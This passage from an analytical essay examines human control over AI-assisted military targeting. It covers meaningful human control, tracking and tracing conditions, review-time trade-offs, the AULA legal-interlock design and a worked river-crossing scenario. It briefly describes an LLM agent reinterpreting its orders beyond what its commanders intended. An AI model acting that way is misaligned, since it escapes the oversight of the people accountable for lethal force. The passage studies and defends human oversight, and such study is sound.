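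War torts would give victims something that a search for culprits may never produce. They would also give states a financial reason to be careful. Say a state had to pay $100,000 for each death, and an unreviewed strike on a building had a 5 percent chance of killing eleven civilians unlawfully. The expected cost would be

0.05 × 11 × $100,000 = $55,000

per strike. Ten minutes of a lawyer's time costs far less, so the state would save money by hiring more lawyers even if they caught only a few of the mistakes.

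But the commander would not pay the compensation herself. She is short of time at ten o'clock, and a charge against the treasury next year won't give her another hour. Liability may persuade the government to send her more advisers, and she may be more likely to use the ones she already has if she could face a court-martial. If the state only had to pay compensation, a rich government could treat the deaths as an operating cost and keep the 30-second approvals.

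When an accident is nobody's fault, compensation and an honest explanation may be all that anyone can fairly demand. The families of the people at the cold store have a claim to more, including being told who decided that thirty seconds were enough, because the strike was preventable and someone chose the procedure that led to it.

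## Keeping human judgment possible

An army that gives an officer thirty seconds to judge each strike could give him ten minutes instead. It would then have to attack fewer targets or attack them more slowly, and let machines act alone only where hardly any judgment is needed. An army that keeps the human judge in this way gives up some military advantage, and how much depends on the limits it chooses.

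### Meaningful human control

People who defend this alternative usually ask for "meaningful human control". They want people to keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to decide on its use and answer for the result. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organization that takes its name from the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. In *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Article 36 (2013) was responding to a British defense ministry document. The ministry had written that letting a drone fire on the evidence of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the software assessed the law's principles properly. Ministers had meanwhile promised that weapons would always remain under human control. The organization thought this promise too vague, because somebody always sets some parameters for a mission and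 that alone is not enough. It listed three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects and why anyone or anything has proposed this particular object as a target.
- **Action.** A person has to do something to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

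A commander who approves 240 strikes in an hour meets the second requirement and perhaps the third, but not the first, because she does not know why the system proposed most of the targets. The organization also insisted on control over each attack. One attack may involve several objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought.

Ships' anti-missile guns were an awkward case because they already fired automatically. Their defenders argued that the crew understands the sensors and decides where and how long the gun is switched on. The organization worried that, without agreed limits, the same argument would be used to defend weapons under less and less human control.

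Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts her, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in any substantive sense. They add that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, that people must be able to intervene in time, and that control needs mechanisms before, during and after an attack.

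These premises rule out the extremes but leave a lot of room between them. Moyes (2016) acknowledged in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that people were using the phrase in different ways. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* demanded control over individual attacks as well as overall operations, and concluded that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee it. A state that accepts anti-missile guns on ships can use the same phrase to mean much less control.

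### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define such control precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They drew on theories of free will, which concern when a person controls her own actions, and proposed two necessary conditions.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the relevant fact is whether children are at the target, the system must register children when they are there and must not register any when they are not. It must do this in varied circumstances, not just the one that arises, and must then change its behavior as the people behind it would want. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from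 photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf.

The system that proposed bombing the cold store had the same fault, because it responded to when the trucks arrived, not what they carried. If the food had come by day, the system might not have proposed the strike, even though nothing that mattered to the commander would have changed.

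The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The condition fails if the programmers know the system's weaknesses but think the commander is responsible, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the system.

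In the cold store strike, the commander probably satisfied the tracing condition, since she knew that the system made mistakes and almost certainly realized that she could be blamed. The tracking condition failed, so the strike was not under meaningful human control, even though someone can be held responsible.

Meeting both conditions does not make an attack lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it. They also leave open whose reasons the system should track. At the workshop, two reasonable commanders would disagree about whether to drop the heavy bomb, and a system cannot follow both. It could follow the officer on duty, but it would first have to learn how she weighs seven deaths, most simply by asking her.

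### Control spread over the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military law, argued in "Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons" (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the person who operates the weapon. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, for example, may never see what he hits. Militaries spread control over a targeting process in which senior officers set the aims, analysts find and check targets, planners match weapons to the targets and estimate civilian harm, a commander approves the attack, a crew carries it out, and others assess the result.

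Ekelhof's point suggests that having a person at the end of the process is not enough to ensure human control. The last officer to approve a strike has little control if the important decision was made years earlier in a database, as at Minab. By the same reasoning, an attack without a final human decision may still be under human control if people made the right decisions beforehand. But a long process gives everyone in it a reason to assume that somebody else has checked.

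According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the legal scholar Mark Roorda suggested that NATO's existing targeting procedures, properly followed, can keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control. They agree that a person can control an event from a distance, but they doubt that following the procedure is enough. A procedure may require a commander to understand the weapon without giving her the means to, and an officer can mark every check as complete without knowing the answers. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former ICTY prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained.

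### What each limit costs

Limits on targets, area, duration and number work together. Let *v* be the number of civilian vehicles that pass through a weapon's search area in an hour, *f* the share that it mistakes for a target, and *t* the hours for which it searches. The expected number of mistaken matches is

*v* × *f* × *t*

If the commander had released the twenty loitering munitions over the town to look for rocket launchers, 200 civilian vehicles might have passed in an hour. If the munitions mistook 0.5 percent of them for launchers, six hours of searching would produce an average of six mistaken matches. At the same error rate, half an hour of searching over a wood where two vehicles pass in an hour would produce an average of 0.005. Limiting the number of munitions caps the damage if these estimates are wrong, because a munition that destroys itself on impact can hit only one vehicle.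 But keeping the munitions away from the town would leave launchers there safe from them, and the enemy would soon notice.

Relying on safe areas also carries a political risk. At an online meeting of the CCW expert group in May 2025, Human Rights Watch warned that a weapon built for use away from civilians is likely to spread or be misused (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). Area limits are set by orders, which the next commander can change.

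To reserve review time, an army first sets how many minutes each review gets, and this determines how many strikes it can carry out. At the same meeting, the Interagency Institute argued that human control is meaningful only while the tempo of operations stays within human cognitive limits. Reserving review time delays strikes, but an army can reduce the delay by hiring more reviewers, which costs much less than most weapons.

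The power to abort a strike is useful only if someone has enough time to use it. Human Rights Watch made this point about "kill switches", and the case of the train on the Serbian railway bridge supports it. Someone must also watch the target. If an army makes 12 strikes an hour and a drone watches each one for its last ten minutes, the army needs two drones in the air at all times, which could otherwise be looking for launchers. A weapon that can be recalled also needs a radio link, which the enemy may jam or use to find the operator.

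Training can reduce automation bias in commanders who overestimate a system. It should include cases in which the software is wrong, such as the workshop with its missing mechanics, because officers who see only its successes learn to approve its recommendations. But training takes officers away from their units, and each software update makes part of the training outdated.

Weapons reviews come earliest. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A review could bar a system from use in towns, or require that it show its evidence to the officer. Not all states publish their reviews, and lawyers can dispute whether the rule covers software that only proposes targets. A review also becomes outdated if the system keeps learning. Reviewing every update would solve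 that problem but delay corrections. The update that made the system count the mechanics as civilians would have had to wait for review, and every workshop strike in the meantime would have relied on the old estimates.

### Legal limits built into the system

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose to build legal limits into AI agents and check them before every act. Their design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is mainly for business and government, with a section on defense. It works as follows:

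1. The army registers each system and links it to the state and to a named officer.
2. A planner writes the mission plan as an ordinary order, but pairs its paragraphs with rules that software can test, for example on the area, the period and the classes of target.
3. The officer approves the plan, which makes her the recorded author of its limits.
4. Before each act, a separate program called the legal interlock checks the act against the rules. It can allow the act, deny it, forward it to a central system or escalate it to a person.
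5. For some kinds of attack, the plan can require separate approval from both the commander and a legal officer.

If the weapon loses contact with headquarters, a chip inside it keeps applying the rules, and its authority ends when it reaches the limits of the plan. A learning component may study how the officer decides the cases that reach her, but it can only make the system more cautious and cannot widen what the plan permits.

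This resembles Arkin's governor. It improves on the governor mainly by taking its limits from a particular officer's plan for a particular mission and by recording who approved what. The plan also limits how many cases the interlock may send to a person. If too many arrive, the system can narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. The commander at the river could use such a limit to stop her staff from approving a thirteenth doubtful strike within the hour.

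The interlock can apply only written rules, and only to the facts it is given. Blycha and colleagues accept that a rule may omit something that turns out to matter. Even a well-written rule could fail at the workshop. If the plan required a lawyer's approval for any strike that would kill more than five civilians, the interlock would still have let the strike through, because the original system treated the mechanics as fighters and so expected 4.0 civilian deaths.

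AULA also cannot make an officer think, though recording a careless approval against her name may encourage her to be careful. Blycha and colleagues leave the judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They describe their claims about preventing certain failures as design claims, and had not reported results from their simulations by November 2026. Their worked military example is a search and rescue drone, and they defer lethal weapons to a later paper. For now, the proposal is a promising way to enforce decisions that people have already made well.

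### The river crossing under limits

At ten o'clock, 228 proposals remain, and this time the commander sets limits instead of approving them all. She divides the work by how much judgment each decision needs.

| | Who decides | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming rockets and shells | The air defense battery, within limits set the day before | As fast as they arrive |
| 90 tanks, guns and radars in open country | A targeting officer, after checking that no civilians are near | One minute each |
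| 138 buildings, vehicles and people | The commander or her deputy, after an adviser's review | At most 12 an hour |

Interception is the easiest task to authorize in advance. Boulanin (2016) observed in *Mapping the Debate on LAWS at the CCW* that armies used their most automated weapons mainly for defense, in predictable settings and against objects. The commander allows the battery to fire by itself between five and nine in the morning at rockets and shells on course to land near the crossing, but only where the debris will fall on the river or on empty fields. After eighty interceptions, someone must renew the permission.

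These limits have drawbacks. Because the Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook friendly aircraft for missiles, she closes that part of the sky to her own helicopters, so wounded soldiers must leave by road. Slow attack drones look too much like her own, so a person has to decide whether to fire at each one, and some drones will get through. The enemy may fire eighty cheap rockets first to use up the permission, so an officer must be ready to renew it.

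Two targeting officers finish reviewing the 90 targets in open country by 10:45. If either of them sees a farmhouse beside a gun, the proposal joins the slower queue. The two advisers review the other 138 at 12 an hour and finish at 9:30 in the evening. Spending five minutes on each of these strikes would take the commander all day, so she gives her deputy authority over half of them.

Some targets will leave during the delay. Suppose 40 of the 138 can move, and each has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any hour. If the advisers review those 40 first, about 6 will have gone before anyone can approve the strike. If they review them last, about 26 will have gone. Changing the order adds no time to the review. But the first bombs may cause the remaining targets to scatter. If the chance of leaving rises to 30 percent an hour, she loses about 17 of the 40 even in the better order. A single strike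 on all the targets at ten o'clock would have hit more of them, but it would also have hit the people at the cold store.

Some of the targets that get away will fire on the commander's soldiers at dawn. The limits therefore put her soldiers at risk, and she would be wrong to tell them otherwise.

She can prepare for the launcher that fires from beside the block of flats. During the evening, the advisers study twenty places from which launchers could reach the crossing, spending ten minutes on each and finishing at ten past eleven. For each place they record who lives there, which weapon would do least harm and how many deaths the commander would accept to stop one launcher from firing. When radar finds the launcher at dawn, she has three minutes to check whether that night's assumptions still hold. Without this work, she would first have to find out who lives in the building.

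### An enemy without such limits

Even if the enemy's software chooses targets in seconds and nobody reviews them, a commander may not bomb unchecked houses just because the enemy does. Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. The enemy also gains little military advantage from killing civilians by mistake. Speed helps him mainly against the commander's guns, vehicles and headquarters, and her own limits allow her to attack the same kinds of target quickly.

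His speed can still change what her limits should be. Greater danger to her soldiers affects what is feasible and raises the military value of destroying a launcher. She might lawfully cut the review of the mobile targets from ten minutes to five, so that the advisers complete 24 an hour. Even if the targets are scattering, she would then lose about 10 of the 40 instead of 17. But an adviser with five minutes is more likely to miss the mechanics. Adding two advisers would save as many targets without shortening any review, though she needs them before the battle starts.

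The enemy can also exploit her caution. If he learns that strikes in a town wait in a queue while strikes in a field do not, he has another reason to hide his launchers in the town. The law forbids him to use civilians as a shield, but she still has to deal with the launchers if he does. She can shift advisers to strikes in towns, or accept that some launchers will survive.

The voluntary limits should give way if the danger is great enough. If an enemy with equally good software is destroying a commander's bridges faster than her staff can find his guns, she might reasonably let software approve strikes on tanks in open country without an officer's review, provided she has good evidence that it is accurate in such cases. The same danger gives her much less reason to remove the review of strikes on buildings and people, because a quick mistake there does nothing to protect her soldiers. A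 treaty that bound both sides would make caution less risky, but each side would struggle to verify it, because an inspector cannot check how long an officer looked at a file as easily as he can count launchers.

### Whether a judgment made in advance counts

The air defense battery will destroy rockets that were not yet targets when the commander gave her permission. States disagree about whether permission given in advance counts as control of the later attack. At the May 2025 meeting, Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target, and Australia did not think the law necessarily requires human control during selection and attack. France wanted careful limits on the mission, but also a person who monitors the system and can sometimes switch it off. Human Rights Watch replied that meaningful control must come "at the time of attack, not long before",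 because someone has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage as circumstances change.

Blycha and colleagues compare an officer who sets limits in advance with an investor who fixes the prices at which a broker may buy and sell shares. Each trade within those limits is fairly attributed to the investor. But suppose a company's factory burns down overnight, its shares fall to her buying price, and the broker buys them. She is responsible for the purchase, but she did not judge whether to buy given the fire. In the same way, a commander may be responsible for an attack under her standing order without having judged whether that attack is proportionate.

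An earlier judgment can settle a later case if no change possible within the limits would alter the answer. Rocket interception comes close to meeting this condition. Any rocket falling towards the crossing is military and carries nobody, and the debris lands in the river, so the commander has already weighed everything that matters, even though she has never seen the particular rocket.

The flats are different because people move in and out of them. If the advisers found the building empty at eleven at night and families returned to shelter in the cellar at four, the commander's earlier answer no longer applies. Her preparation was worth doing, but she still has to judge the strike at dawn. When loitering munitions are used over a busy town, almost everything relevant can change, so a commander can decide very little hours in advance. Human Rights Watch is therefore right about most strikes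 that may harm civilians, but too strict about interception.

Davidovic has another objection to relying on earlier judgment. She accepts that a person need not decide at every step. But she argues that once too much lies between the judgment and the outcome, the judgment no longer serves the purposes people want it for: safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. Because an LLM agent keeps reinterpreting its orders, neither the commander's intention nor the developer's may explain why it attacked one target and not another.

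This objection has little force against the battery. If someone asks why it destroyed a particular rocket, the commander's order is a good answer. The objection is much stronger against an agent ordered to "protect the crossing", because that order does not explain why the agent decided that a workshop was worth bombing or that three mechanics were fighters. How much the machine has reinterpreted the order matters more here than how much time has passed, so a precise rule from the day before may explain an attack better than a vague instruction from a minute before.

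### Davidovic's two proposals

Davidovic rejects a ban on LLM agents for data fusion and battle management as unrealistic, because industry already uses such agents widely and armies want them. Wide use does not rule out a ban, since many states gave up anti-personnel mines that their armies had relied on for decades. But inspectors can find and destroy mines more easily than software agents, which an army can hide inside a permitted program. A ban would also leave more sensor data unexamined, including some that would show launchers. A narrower rule might be easier to defend. It would let agents search the data for vehicles but not decide whether a person is a fighter.

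Her other proposal is to rethink the role of human judgment. Where people cannot judge effectively, she thinks insisting on their approval is "window dressing" and distracts from measures that might work. She wants better testing, including tests of people and machines working together, and safeguards that a language model does not interpret for itself. AULA's fixed rules are one such safeguard. Where human judgment remains useful, she wants limits on how far it may be from the outcome. Those limits should depend on why people wanted the judgment and on how people explain outcomes in law and ordinary language. Officials who supervise an AI overseer, for instance, would need different training from those who judge strikes.

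She is right that a useless signature should not count as a safeguard. But before an army gives up on human judgment, it should have to show that it did not make that judgment ineffective by employing too few advisers. At the river, two advisers were enough to review every doubtful strike before the crossing.

Davidovic does not say exactly how far from the strike a human judgment may be, and a single distance would suit few cases. If the purpose is safety, a tested rule from the day before may be close enough. If it is dignity, someone should have considered the people the strike may kill, so an order that never mentions them is too far. For the workshop, the army could require the agent to attach the original footage to its conclusion that the three men are fighters. The adviser could then look at what they are doing, decide for herself whether they are civilians, and still have most of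 her ten minutes left.
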